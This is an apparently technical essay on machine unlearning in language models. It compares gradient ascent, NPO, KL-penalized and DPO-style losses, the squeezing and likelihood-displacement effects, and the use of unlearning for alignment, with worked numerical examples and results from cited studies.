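Whether a refusal or a false answer counts as successful unlearning depends on the goal. One goal is to match the retrained model, so the model should behave as if it had never read about Carmen Montenegro. Another goal is to give acceptable answers, so the model should not tell people that she writes historical fiction, whatever it has read. The two goals can conflict. If the retrained model guesses historical fiction 20% of the time, a model that never names this genre gives acceptable answers but doesn't match the retrained model.

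Papers on unlearning often define the goal as matching a retrained model but work toward suppressing the forgotten content. Zhang and colleagues define unlearning this way, but they also write that minimizing the NPO loss makes the forget-set probabilities "as small as possible" and that this fits the goal of unlearning. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, train image-describing models to forget concepts such as dogs, or the faces of certain public figures. Their formal criterion is that the output distribution should match the retrained model's, but they measure forgetting by how often the output omits the forbidden words.

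### Penalizing one answer under a KL penalty

The derivation of DPO included the optimal policy for any reward under a KL penalty, which is the reference model reweighted by exp(R/β). Suppose the reward is −c for the unwanted answer y and zero for every other answer, and let p be the probability that the reference model gives to y. Then

π*(y|x) = p·e^(−c/β) / Z

π*(y′|x) = π_ref(y′|x) / Z for every other answer y′

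where Z = 1 − p + p·e^(−c/β). Jia and colleagues write down the same solution for a penalty that grows with the number of forbidden words. The unwanted answer shrinks, and all the others grow by the same factor 1/Z. If romance was twice as likely as crime before, it still is.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of the answer divided by the probability of everything else. The penalty multiplies the odds of y by e^(−c/β). To lower its probability from p to q, the penalty therefore has to be

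c = β·[ log( p/(1−p) ) − log( q/(1−q) ) ]

In the Montenegro example, the reference model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 0.9, and the retrained model would give it 0.2. The odds have to fall from 9 to 0.25, a factor of 36. The natural logarithm of 36 is about 3.6, so the right penalty is c ≈ 3.6β, or 0.36 with β = 0.1. Half that penalty would leave the probability at 0.6, and twice as much would reduce it to 0.007.

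The right penalty varies by question. If the model has memorized the title of one of Montenegro's novels and gives it 99.9%, while the retrained model would guess it once in a million tries, the right penalty is 20.7β. A penalty of 3.6β would leave the title at 97%, while 20.7β on the genre would make the model avoid historical fiction almost entirely. Existing methods seem to treat examples unevenly. On the 5% TOFU task, Yang and colleagues found that even SatImp, which they describe as the previous state of the art, unlearned some examples too much and others too little, as judged by their energy measure.

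Developers who write the penalty by hand tend to make it large. Jia and colleagues used 30β for each forbidden word when training a model to forget animals and 60β for faces. At the optimum, a penalty of 30β would reduce the probability of "historical fiction" to about one in a trillion. Their training uses GRPO, so it doesn't lead exactly to this optimum, but a penalty that large doesn't allow for the occasional correct guess.

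### The missing stopping point

Training with a KL penalty and the right c would stop at 20%. GA and NPO have no such stopping point, so they overshoot if training goes on long enough. When "historical fiction" reaches 20%, its log-ratio is log(0.2/0.9), or −1.5. At that point GA still lowers the answer's probability, and NPO's weight W with β = 0.1 is 0.93, barely below its initial value of 1.

No single value of β would make NPO stop in the right place for both the genre and the book title. For W to fall to 1% at the target, β would have to be about 3.5 for the genre and about 0.4 for the book title.

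Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GA may first move a model closer to the retrained one and then past it, and they think some divergence is perhaps unavoidable. But undoing a finite amount of training should take a finite change, which can be calculated in simpler statistical models. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, note that the original model minimizes the total loss, so its retain and forget gradients cancel. At the retrained model, the retain gradient alone is zero. Moving from the original model to the retrained one must therefore change the retain gradient by exactly the forget gradient at the original model. Their method computes this forget gradient once, then adjusts the weights until the retain gradient has changed by that amount. GA recomputes the forget gradient at every step, so it has no fixed amount to reach.

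They prove that the method is optimal for squared loss, assuming, among other things, that the model has far fewer parameters than the forget set has examples. Language models have far more parameters than this assumption allows, and developers don't train them to an exact minimum. The result shows that overshooting isn't inherent in unlearning, but it doesn't provide a stopping rule for language models.

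*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux et al., 2025) shows how the length of training can replace the penalty. In each round of its method, the language model generates several answers to a forget prompt, a Bradley–Terry model selects one, favoring those with high reward, and the language model trains on the selected answer. The forget-set answer never appears in the loss. If the language model generated very many answers per round and fitted the selected ones perfectly, each round would multiply an answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(R/τ), where τ is the selection temperature. After T rounds, the result would be the KL-penalized optimum with β = τ/T.

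With a reward of 0 for historical fiction, 1 for any other genre and τ = 1, the probability of historical fiction would fall to 31% after three rounds and 14% after four, dropping below the retrained model's 20%. Scholten and colleagues prove that, without approximation errors, only the answers with the highest reward remain in the limit of many rounds, so the probability of historical fiction would go to 0.

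In practice, NPO may not overshoot by much. On TOFU, its forget quality rose over several epochs and then stayed level. With a retain loss weighted 12 times as heavily as the NPO term, forget quality passed the 0.05 threshold even when the forget set contained 90% of the authors. Zhang and colleagues tuned that weight, presumably using TOFU's retrained model, which developers normally lack.

### When the optimum equals the retrained model

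The KL-penalized optimum equals the retrained model if c has the right value for each prompt and the retrained model keeps all the other answers in the same proportions as the reference model does. The second condition always holds when there are only two possible answers, because then there is only one other answer. With more answers, retraining usually changes the proportions.

Paraphrases are one reason. Suppose the reference model answers "historical fiction" 60% of the time, "historical novels" 30% and "romance" 10%, and the forget set contains only the words "historical fiction". Even an infinite penalty can only remove that answer and rescale the rest, which gives "historical novels" 75% and "romance" 25%. The model still reveals the genre 75% of the time, down from 90%. Penalizing every wording would solve this, so Jia and colleagues list synonyms for "dog" such as "puppy", "hound"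 and "beagle", but listing every way of stating a fact is much harder.

Related questions are another reason. The reward is zero on every other prompt, so the optimal policy for those prompts is the reference model. If someone asks whether Montenegro writes historical fiction, the optimal policy answers yes as often as the reference model does, while the retrained model would not. Jia and colleagues similarly warn that a model that no longer names the football manager Alex Ferguson may still answer yes when asked whether a photo shows him. In a real network, prompts share weights, so training on one question also changes the answers to others, but the objective doesn't specify how those answers should change.

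The proportions also change because the retrained model confuses things that resemble each other. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained an image classifier on ten kinds of objects and retrained it without automobiles. The retrained classifier labeled most automobiles as trucks. It did so more often than one would predict by deleting "automobile" from the original classifier's probabilities and rescaling the rest. Deleting and rescaling in this way gives the optimum above with an infinite penalty.

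They used this difference to test whether a model had ever learned about automobiles. For each model, they fitted a simple rule that separates trucks from other objects by the model's score for "truck", then applied it to pictures of automobiles. The rule classified 90% of the automobiles as trucks with retrained models but only 17% with a model unlearned by GA, so an observer could tell the two apart. Their own method raises the target probability of each remaining class according to its similarity to the forgotten one, which brought the share to 84%. In the formula above, this means the other answers no longer all have a reward of zero.

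In principle, a suitable reward can make the optimum equal any target that the reference model doesn't rule out. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes such a reward as a correction to the log-probabilities. For unlearning, it would be

R(x,y) = β·log( π_retrained(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Substituting this into exp(R/β) cancels π_ref and leaves the retrained model. A KL-penalized objective can therefore express the goal of unlearning exactly, but writing the reward requires already knowing the retrained model's probabilities.

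*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) estimates the target instead. It runs the original model on examples that were not in its training data, then trains the forget-set predictions toward the model's predictions on those examples. For Montenegro, this would mean asking the model about novelists absent from its training data and using the frequencies of its guesses as the target. Those guesses would include historical fiction at roughly the rate for an unknown novelist, but they would miss anything that Montenegro's name suggests.

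### Three models that withhold an answer

Suppose someone asks three models for Montenegro's genre and none gives the correct answer, historical fiction. The first was never trained on the answer and guesses another genre. The second retains the answer but refuses to give it, and the third retains it but gives a false one. We can't tell from a single reply which goal each model meets, but we can compare the losses.

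Suppose the model that was never taught the fact assigns 20% probability to historical fiction and the rest to romance. The other two models assign 0.1% to historical fiction, and one assigns the rest to the refusal while the other assigns it to romance. As before, the reference model assigns 90% to historical fiction, 10% to romance and e^(−28) to the refusal, and β is 0.1. The two models that don't refuse also assign e^(−28) to the refusal. The last row is the KL-penalized objective with the right penalty, written as a loss and divided by β. Lower values are better in every row.

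| Loss | Never taught | Refuses | Gives a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | −1.6 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| IDK fine-tuning | 28 | 0.001 | 28 |
| IDK-DPO | 6.2 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| KL penalty with c = 3.6β | 2.1 | 28 | 2.3 |

GA and NPO don't distinguish the refusing model from the one that gives false answers, and they score both above the model that was never taught. IDK fine-tuning and IDK-DPO favor the refusing model. Only the KL-penalized objective scores the never-taught model best, and its lead over the model that gives false answers is small. This objective scores the refusing model worst by far because the reference model almost never refused this question.

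More questions would expose the differences. If the question is multiple choice and "I don't know" isn't an option, the refusing model may pick the right genre, as in the tests that Gu and colleagues called masked knowledge. The model that gives false answers can also reveal the fact. With five genres to choose from, a model that was never taught the fact might give each a probability of about 20%. A model trained to avoid the true genre might give it almost no probability, so anyone who can see the probabilities could find it by picking the least likely option. Scholten and colleagues describe this kind of leak in earlier unlearning methods and attribute it to the unnatural suppression of correct answers.

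A model that was never taught a fact may also give worse answers than one that refuses. Jia and colleagues noticed that one of their models, Qwen3-VL-4B, tended to name the wrong person when it didn't recognize a face. They trained it to apologize and say it couldn't identify the person. This improves the output but may move the model further from the retrained one.

The same tension appears in their remedy for false descriptions. Suppose a model describes a photo as a dog 90% of the time, a rabbit 9% and an animal 1%. If the developers only add a very large penalty on "dog", the model answers "rabbit" 90% of the time and "animal" 10%. If they also add a reward of 4.6β for "animal", its weight grows about a hundredfold, and the split becomes 8% "rabbit" and 92% "animal". Jia and colleagues prove that such a reward always makes false descriptions less likely at the optimum, because it increases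 Z and leaves the numerators of the false answers unchanged. The proof assumes that false descriptions never earn the reward, but "this animal is a rabbit" would earn it. Judging by the automobiles and trucks, a model that had never seen a dog might well call it some other animal, so an accurate but vague answer may still differ from the retrained model's.

### Harmful behavior and factual knowledge

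If developers want to stop harmful behavior, a refusal may be enough. A chatbot can stop insulting users without behaving as if it had never read an insult, and it may need to recognize insults to avoid them. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about copyright: a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to be able to identify Spiderman.

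In the statistical literature, Xie and colleagues make a related distinction between two purposes of unlearning. Unlearning for privacy or copyright should produce a model indistinguishable from one trained on the retain set alone. Unlearning to correct for outliers or biased data doesn't strictly require the result to be independent of the forget set. They place the safety alignment of language models in the second category, along with their own method, although that method still aims to estimate the model trained on the retain set alone. On their account, then, the two purposes can share a target and differ in how strictly the result has to match it.

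They also count removing hazardous knowledge, such as how to develop biological weapons, as safety alignment, which is debatable. The desired behavior is a refusal, but the information makes the model dangerous, and someone who gets around the refusal can still obtain it. Developers therefore have reason to want the knowledge removed, even though no individual has asked for their data to be deleted. Matching a model retrained without the data may not be enough either, since a capable model might work out part of the information from ordinary science.

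A model that refuses to answer questions about private or copyrighted facts may still contain them, and the refusal may reveal that someone asked for their deletion. If a model discusses 199 novelists but declines to discuss Montenegro, people can infer that she is a special case. A model that guessed her genre, as it would for any novelist absent from its training data, wouldn't single her out.

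The law doesn't always require removal, however. Bogen and colleagues discuss a 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that Google should hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Hiding results in this way is close to suppression. They contrast this with the complaint that a company trained on someone's data without permission, where hiding the outputs may be irrelevant. A model retrained without that person's data might satisfy them even if it could still infer things about them from other people's data.

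### Suppression, removal and what can be tested

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are "fundamentally different goals". For them, removal concerns the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters. They say suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning and have more in common with alignment. Under this classification, all the losses derived from DPO are suppression methods, since none of them guarantees anything about the parameters.

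They argue that suppression can leave the information in the model, and that removal doesn't guarantee suppression, because models generalize. A model retrained without a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses, can still draw something close to Mickey Mouse, because its training data include photographs people took of him, for example at Disney World. A model that was never trained on a patient's records might still infer the patient's illness from similar patients and from details in the prompt.

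They also doubt that retraining should be considered the "gold standard". The choice of which data to leave out can be arbitrary. For example, a request to forget a person might or might not cover family photos with that person in the background. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can give different answers. The 20% in the Montenegro example would therefore vary from one retraining to the next, and so would the right penalty. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise calls on researchers to examine whether retraining is the right standard for language models. It also proves, under certain assumptions, that the average loss in KL-penalized training approaches that of the best model trained on the retain set alone, although two models with the same average loss can still give different answers about Montenegro.

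The main reply is practical, since people can test outputs but can't look up a fact in a model's parameters the way they can in a database. Scholten and colleagues aim to remove information from outputs partly because the retrained model is usually unavailable. Even TOFU's comparison with the retrained model uses outputs. If no prompt, further training or inspection of the weights could extract more about Montenegro from an edited model than from a retrained one, it is hard to say what further removal would accomplish.

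This reply works for information but only partly for consent. Someone who wants a fact to be unobtainable has what they want once every attempt to extract it fails, and suppression can be judged by how much effort extraction takes. Bogen and colleagues themselves expect that regulators would assess suppression this way, for example through red teaming, where testers try to extract the information. These tests can prove that information remains but not that it is gone, because they cover only some possible prompts and attacks. Someone who objects to the use of their data, however, objects to how the model was made, and two models with identical outputs can have been trained differently.

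## Where the probability goes when an answer is pushed down

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so if GA or NPO makes "historical fiction" less likely, other answers must become more likely. Neither loss specifies which. At the KL-penalized optimum, the probability of every other answer would grow by the same factor. Gradient training distributes the freed probability less evenly, and some of it can go to rewordings of the fact the model was supposed to forget.

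### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a *squeezing effect*, in which pushing one answer down during training moves most of the freed probability to the other answer that was already most likely. This happens because of the softmax function. A GA step of size η on an answer y lowers its logit by η·(1 − π(y)) and raises the logit of every other answer y′ by η·π(y′). The logit of an answer with a probability of 60% therefore rises twelve times as much as that of an answer with 5%.

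Suppose the model is partway through forgetting Montenegro's genre and has four possible answers. The table shows one GA step on "historical fiction" with η = 1, assuming each answer has its own logit. The last column shows what would happen if the probabilities of the other answers all grew by the same factor.

| Answer | Before | After the GA step | Equal growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| romance | 60% | 72.5% | 64.9% |
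| crime | 25% | 21.3% | 27.0% |
| historical fiction | 10% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| fantasy | 5% | 3.5% | 5.4% |

Historical fiction loses 7.3 percentage points, but romance gains 12.5, because crime and fantasy lose probability too.

A short calculation shows that, for a small step pushing down answer y, another answer y′ gains probability exactly when π(y′) > S − π(y), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. In the table, this threshold is 0.335, so only romance gains. If the answer to forget has a probability of at least one half, the threshold is zero or lower and every other answer gains. Squeezing should therefore be mild when unlearning starts on a well-memorized answer and get worse as that answer becomes unlikely. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's finding that the effect is strongest when the answer being pushed down is already improbable.

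NPO's fading weight makes the steps smaller at that later stage, which slows the squeezing. But for a single forget-set answer, it doesn't change the direction of the steps. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) similarly reduces the gradient whenever the target's probability is extremely low. It also reproduces squeezing in a bare softmax, without a language model.

In a real network the logits aren't independent, because the same weights produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training step on the log-probability of any other answer as a product of three factors:

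Δ log π ≈ −η · A · K · G

G is the push that the loss applies to the logits of the training example. K measures how strongly a change on that example carries over to the other answer, and A accounts for probabilities adding up to one. A rewording of the forgotten answer resembles it, so K lowers the rewording's probability too, but the softmax raises that probability if it is already high.

Ren and Sutherland observed squeezing in DPO, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The preferred answers, the rejected answers and the rewordings of both all became less likely. To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answers. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. By comparison, supervised training had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers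 from −130 to −90. The rise under DPO shows that the model was putting more probability on the tokens it already ranked highest, although these tokens don't form a text that the model would write, since each was predicted from the preceding part of the preferred answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing certainty could explain why some models trained with DPO repeat phrases.

Their remedy is to train the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the rejected answers are no longer improbable when DPO starts pushing them down. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's answers beat those of a model trained the ordinary way in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. Unlearning begins in a similar state without this extra training, because the model has already memorized the answers in the forget set.

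### Likelihood displacement in DPO

DPO names a preferred answer, but the probability taken from the rejected answer doesn't have to go there. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's log-ratio falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It is benign if the probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

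In a simplified version of the problem, each run used one prompt and two one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred and rejected | Preferred word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
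| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes, and variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yeah, and variants of "yes" and "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of "sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | variants of "Yes" |

Teaching OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never" thus made it say "Yes".

The squeezing effect can't explain this case. DPO pushes one word up and the other down after the same prompt, so the lifts and drops that the softmax gives to all the other words cancel. If each word had its own independent logit, the preferred word would always gain. GA and NPO leave out the preferred answer, so they have only one half of the gradient, and nothing cancels the lift to the most likely alternatives. In IDK-DPO, this lift cancels at the first token where the refusal and the forget-set answer differ, but not after that, because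 the two answers then continue from different text.

Razin and colleagues trace displacement to features that words share. A word's logit is the inner product of the model's hidden state and that word's vector. Training on the pair moves the hidden state along the difference between the two words' vectors, and other words gain if their vectors point in that direction.

Suppose the vectors have two components, one for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (2, 0), "Never" at (3, 1) and "Yes" at (−2, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, −1). Adding this difference to the hidden state changes the logit of "No" by −2, that of "Never" by −4 and that of "Yes" by +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but the only logit that rises is that of "Yes". This happens because the subtraction cancels most of what "No" and "Never" have in common, and the remainder points away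 from negation.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity), from the model's hidden states. They sorted preference pairs by this score, trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and found that groups with higher scores always had more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict displacement.

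DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests instead cut the share of training requests it refused from 74.4% to 33.4%. The model wrote two answers to each request, and the preference labels favored refusals over other answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of the other. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusals more than adding a supervised term did.

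Pairs that set a refusal against a real answer tended to have low scores. IDK-DPO uses only such pairs, so displacement should be less of a problem there. AltPO may be more exposed, because its preferred and rejected answers may be nearly the same sentence with a different genre. But the number of edits predicted displacement poorly, so we can't know without computing the scores.

### Rewordings of the forgotten answer

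In unlearning, the most likely alternative to a memorized answer may be the same answer in other words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* that this makes much unlearning "spurious". They trained Llama 3.2 1B with NPO on the 10% TOFU task and asked it what language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original answer was that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Training reduced that answer's probability from 0.98 to 0.06 and word overlap with it from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still answered, "She mainly writes in English."

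The earlier example of a reworded answer, where the forget set contains only the words "historical fiction", shows how squeezing makes this worse. The table shows the effect of four GA steps with η = 1, again with an independent logit for each answer.

| | historical fiction | historical novels | romance | Reveals the genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |
| After four GA steps | 1.4% | 93.2% | 5.3% | 94.7% |
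| Equal growth to the same point | 1.4% | 73.9% | 24.6% | 75.4% |

The model now almost never produces the forgotten wording, but its answers reveal the genre more often than before unlearning. In a real network, K would also lower the probability of "historical novels", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

Li and colleagues measured where the probability goes by collecting many answers from the original model and sorting them by likelihood into a top 20%, a middle 40% and a bottom 40%. They used a language model to compare meanings, and the most likely answers were closest to the original answers. Early in training, both GA and NPO raised the probability of these answers. GA later degraded the whole model, including these answers, but NPO preserved their probability.

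In Ren and Sutherland's result, by contrast, rewordings of the rejected answer became less likely. A plausible explanation is that ChatGPT wrote those rewordings, while Li and colleagues used answers that the model itself considered likely, which are the only kind that squeezing favors.

The case of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is weak evidence on its own, because a model that had never read about her might also guess English. The comparison with a retrained model is more convincing. NPO's answers were considerably closer in meaning to the original answers than the retrained model's, and almost as close as the original model's most likely answers.

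The proposed remedy is to push down the model's likely answers along with the forget-set answer, in one of two ways. BS-S (bootstrapping at the level of sequences) samples confident answers from the model and adds them to the forget set. With λ as their share of the loss, it minimizes

(1 − λ)·L(forget set) + λ·L(sampled answers)

where L can be any unlearning loss. D2O, the alignment method that compares a harmful answer with the model's own answers, makes those answers more likely. BS-S makes them less likely, since the model's own answers to forget prompts probably contain the fact. This works best if developers sample before unlearning. If they keep sampling during training, the model may by then be guessing "romance", and BS-S would push down a harmless guess.

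At each token position, BS-T's target mixes the true token, with weight 1 − λ, and the model's own predictions over its k most likely tokens, with weight λ. Li and colleagues describe this as spreading the push over the neighboring answers. But if those k tokens hold nearly all the probability, and the predictions enter the mixture unsmoothed, the gradient on the logits becomes (1 − λ) times GA's, which makes the step smaller but leaves its direction unchanged. BS-T can change the direction only to the extent that probability lies outside the k tokens or a temperature reshapes the predictions.

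The results fit this difference. The table shows an aggregate score (higher is better) for forgetting and utility, measured for Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU. All the methods include a retain loss.

| Method | Forget 10% | Forget 5% | Forget 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BS-S | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Retrained model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

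BS-S came first each time, although its lead on the 10% task is tiny. On WMDP, with the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr, it lowered accuracy on dangerous biology questions to 26%, about the level of guessing, and scored 54% on a test of general knowledge. On the same two tests, NPO scored 27% and 44%, and RMU scored 29% and 55%.

These scores rely partly on the kind of measure that Li and colleagues criticize for missing rewordings. A separate test addresses this problem more directly by having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the answers, and in it both new methods did better than the existing ones at producing natural answers that differed in meaning from the originals. The log-probabilities of the forget-set answers and of the likely alternatives also fell steadily during training.

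### Testing where the negative term steers a model

Squeezing describes a single update, but a training run contains many. In DPO and reinforcement learning, the loss also combines a negative term, which pushes some answers down, with a positive term, which pushes others up. Wang and colleagues separated the two terms over whole runs in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, the study that found signs of a stable implicit target in NPO.

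Their test, *endpoint probing*, checks whether a step at an earlier checkpoint moves the model towards the final model's answers (the endpoints). With L_end for the ordinary prediction loss on those answers, the score is

δ = ∇L_end · ∇L

where L is the training loss or one of its terms. This is the gradient effect used earlier to compare GA with NPO, with the final answers in place of the forget or retain set. One small step of size η on L reduces the endpoint loss by about η·δ, so a positive δ means movement towards the final answers and a negative δ means movement away. Gradients add, so the score of the whole loss is the sum of the scores of its two terms.

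| Training | Whole loss | Positive term | Negative term |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | towards | none | towards |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | towards | towards | no clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | towards | towards, later away | away, later towards |
| PPO | near zero, slightly away | towards | away |
| GRPO | varies around zero | towards | away |

The NPO runs on TOFU lasted 70 steps without a retain loss, and Wang and colleagues probed them every ten steps, using answers to reworded versions of the forget questions as endpoints. The score stayed positive, but in the larger model, Llama 3.2 3B, the angle between the two gradients approached a right angle as training went on, so the steering might not last through a longer run. The findings of Li and colleagues suggest what part of the implicit target may be. If NPO moves probability to rewordings, some of the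 answers it steadily steers towards may restate the forgotten facts.

The DPO experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B with UltraFeedback, a dataset of preference pairs. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, the positive term moved the model towards its final answers. On helpfulness prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the positive term did this early in training while the negative term opposed it, and later the two terms switched roles.

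A loss term that opposes the endpoints can still help training. The negative term does this early in training and the positive term does it late. When Wang and colleagues removed either term during the period when it opposes the endpoints, the models won fewer comparisons against the model from before DPO. They conclude that the opposing term acts as a regularizer that keeps the other term from going too far. Their improved version of DPO complicates this reading because it weakens the opposing term, by gradually shifting weight from the positive term to the negative one. Several schedules of this kind raised Qwen3-1.7B's win rate from 72% to between 84% and 88%. GPT-5.5 judged these comparisons without correcting for answer length, so longer answers may account for some of the gain.

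Like GRPO, PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement-learning method that trains on answers the model has just written. In PPO, with the same two models, the positive term pointed towards the endpoints and the negative term pointed away, and they nearly canceled. GRPO's terms were opposed in the same way on three tasks: calling software functions, handling simulated retail customers and solving mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative term helps the model keep exploring alternatives to the answers it favors.

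*SPS* (2026) gives a seemingly conflicting account of reinforcement learning, attributing the loss of variety in a model's answers to squeezing, in which pushing down unlikely tokens concentrates probability on the most likely one. Both accounts may be right. A model mostly samples likely tokens, and pushing one of these down spreads probability over the alternatives. It also occasionally samples unlikely tokens, and pushing those down causes squeezing. The balance would depend on the task and on how certain the model already is.

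Fresh samples alone don't explain why DPO differs from PPO and GRPO. When Wang and colleagues ran DPO on pairs that the model had just written, the positive and negative terms still swapped roles between steps 120 and 150 of 240. They also trained a small model on its own answers, with a stronger model grading each token. In that run, the negative term pointed towards the endpoints throughout, and the positive term began to point away from them near the end. They ran each test only once, but both suggest that the objective and its source of feedback matter more than where the answers came from.

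### The limits of a first-order measure

The score δ treats the endpoint loss as a straight line around the current weights. Wang and colleagues show that the error for one step is at most

½·H·η²·‖∇L‖²

where H measures how sharply the endpoint loss curves. Halving the step size halves the predicted change but reduces this bound to a quarter, so small steps are safer. The sign of δ is guaranteed to be right only if δ is larger in size than ½·H·η·‖∇L‖². PPO's overall score was close to zero, so the finding that it pointed slightly away from the endpoints is much less certain than the opposition between its two terms. To check the approximation, they took real steps on copies of the model, for DPO and for PPO. The measured changes matched the scores almost perfectly.

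But those were plain gradient steps, while the training used AdamW, which adds momentum and rescales each weight's update. The score shows which way a term pushes the model at a checkpoint, but the optimizer may move it in a somewhat different direction. The checkpoints were also far apart in some runs, such as every 400 steps for PPO with Pythia, and the score could change sign between them.

The choice of endpoint also matters. Training doesn't automatically point towards its own final answers, as PPO's overall score stayed near zero. Even when the score is positive, the final answers are just the ones the model happened to reach, and they may not be good.

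The same negative term can therefore steer a model, restrain another term or keep alternatives open, depending on the rest of the objective. A finding about rejected answers in DPO or GRPO doesn't automatically apply to NPO, which has no positive term to counteract the negative one. Developers usually add a retain loss to NPO, which might restrain the negative term as the preferred answers do in DPO. Wang and colleagues ran NPO without a retain loss, so their results don't show whether it does.

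## Unlearning used as a method of alignment

If NPO is DPO without the preferred answer, then unlearning bad answers should align a model, at least in part. This is attractive because bad answers are easier to collect than good ones. Users report harmful answers and testers can provoke more of them automatically, while good answers often have to be written by hand. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) proposed this use of unlearning before NPO existed, and claimed better alignment than RLHF in 2% of the computing time.

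### The three-part loss

Their forget set pairs harmful prompts with harmful answers, and neither has to come from the model's training data. There may be no retrained model to match, then, and Yao and colleagues explicitly drop that standard. They want the model's answers to differ from the harmful ones as much as possible. The loss is

L(θ) = ε₁·L_GA + ε₂·L_random + ε₃·L_normal

L_GA is the gradient ascent loss on the harmful answers. L_random is the ordinary prediction loss on harmful prompts paired with irrelevant answers taken from a dataset of harmless questions. L_normal is a retain loss, the KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. The ε's are weights.

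When ε₁ = ε₂, the first two parts are, up to scale, the small-β limit of a DPO loss that prefers an irrelevant answer to the harmful one. IDK-DPO has the same limit, but with a refusal in place of the irrelevant answer. The method therefore also gives the model answers to imitate. Because these answers are irrelevant, they don't teach the model what to say to a harmful prompt, but they do train it to keep writing sentences.

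Two observations shaped the training. First, with GA alone, the model still gave harmful answers after about 200 batches, even though its prediction loss on the listed harmful answers had passed 60. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, by which time it was producing blanks. The model can evidently assign a very low probability to the listed answers and still give other harmful answers to the same prompts. Second, if the harmful and harmless prompts have different formats, the model can learn to respond to the format alone, so Yao and colleagues matched the formats.

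The experiments covered three tasks and used two OPT models (older open models from Meta) and Llama-2-7B. The figures here are for Llama-2-7B trained using GA with the retain loss.

- **Harmful answers.** The share of harmful answers fell from 54% to 2% on the training prompts, and from 51.5% to 1% on new ones.
- **Copyrighted text.** The model had first been fine-tuned on a Harry Potter book. The share of prompts that made it leak the text fell from 81% to 0%, and its completions were mostly one repeated character.
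- **False answers.** On deliberately misleading questions, the share of false answers fell from 49.5% to 13%, and on new questions of the same kind from 45.5% to 8.5%.

The third result is less surprising than it looks, because the model only had to recognize misleading questions and not answer them, and these differed in style from the ordinary questions in the retain loss. Yao and colleagues weren't trying to make the model answer correctly, which unlearning shouldn't achieve, since removing one false answer doesn't correct another.

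### The comparison with RLHF

The comparison used OPT-1.3B and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful questions. In the table, diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the answers to the training prompts. The last column is a reward model's score for answers to ordinary questions (higher is better).

| Training | Harmful, training prompts | Harmful, new prompts | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
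| None | 47% | 53% | 0.79 | −3.60 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 38% | 0.80 | −2.92 |
| Full RLHF | 4% | 7.5% | 0.87 | −3.21 |
| GA | 1% | 3% | 0.12 | −3.84 |
| GA with irrelevant answers | 6% | 7% | 0.83 | −2.98 |
| GA with a fixed refusal | 1% | 3% | 0.86 | −3.26 |

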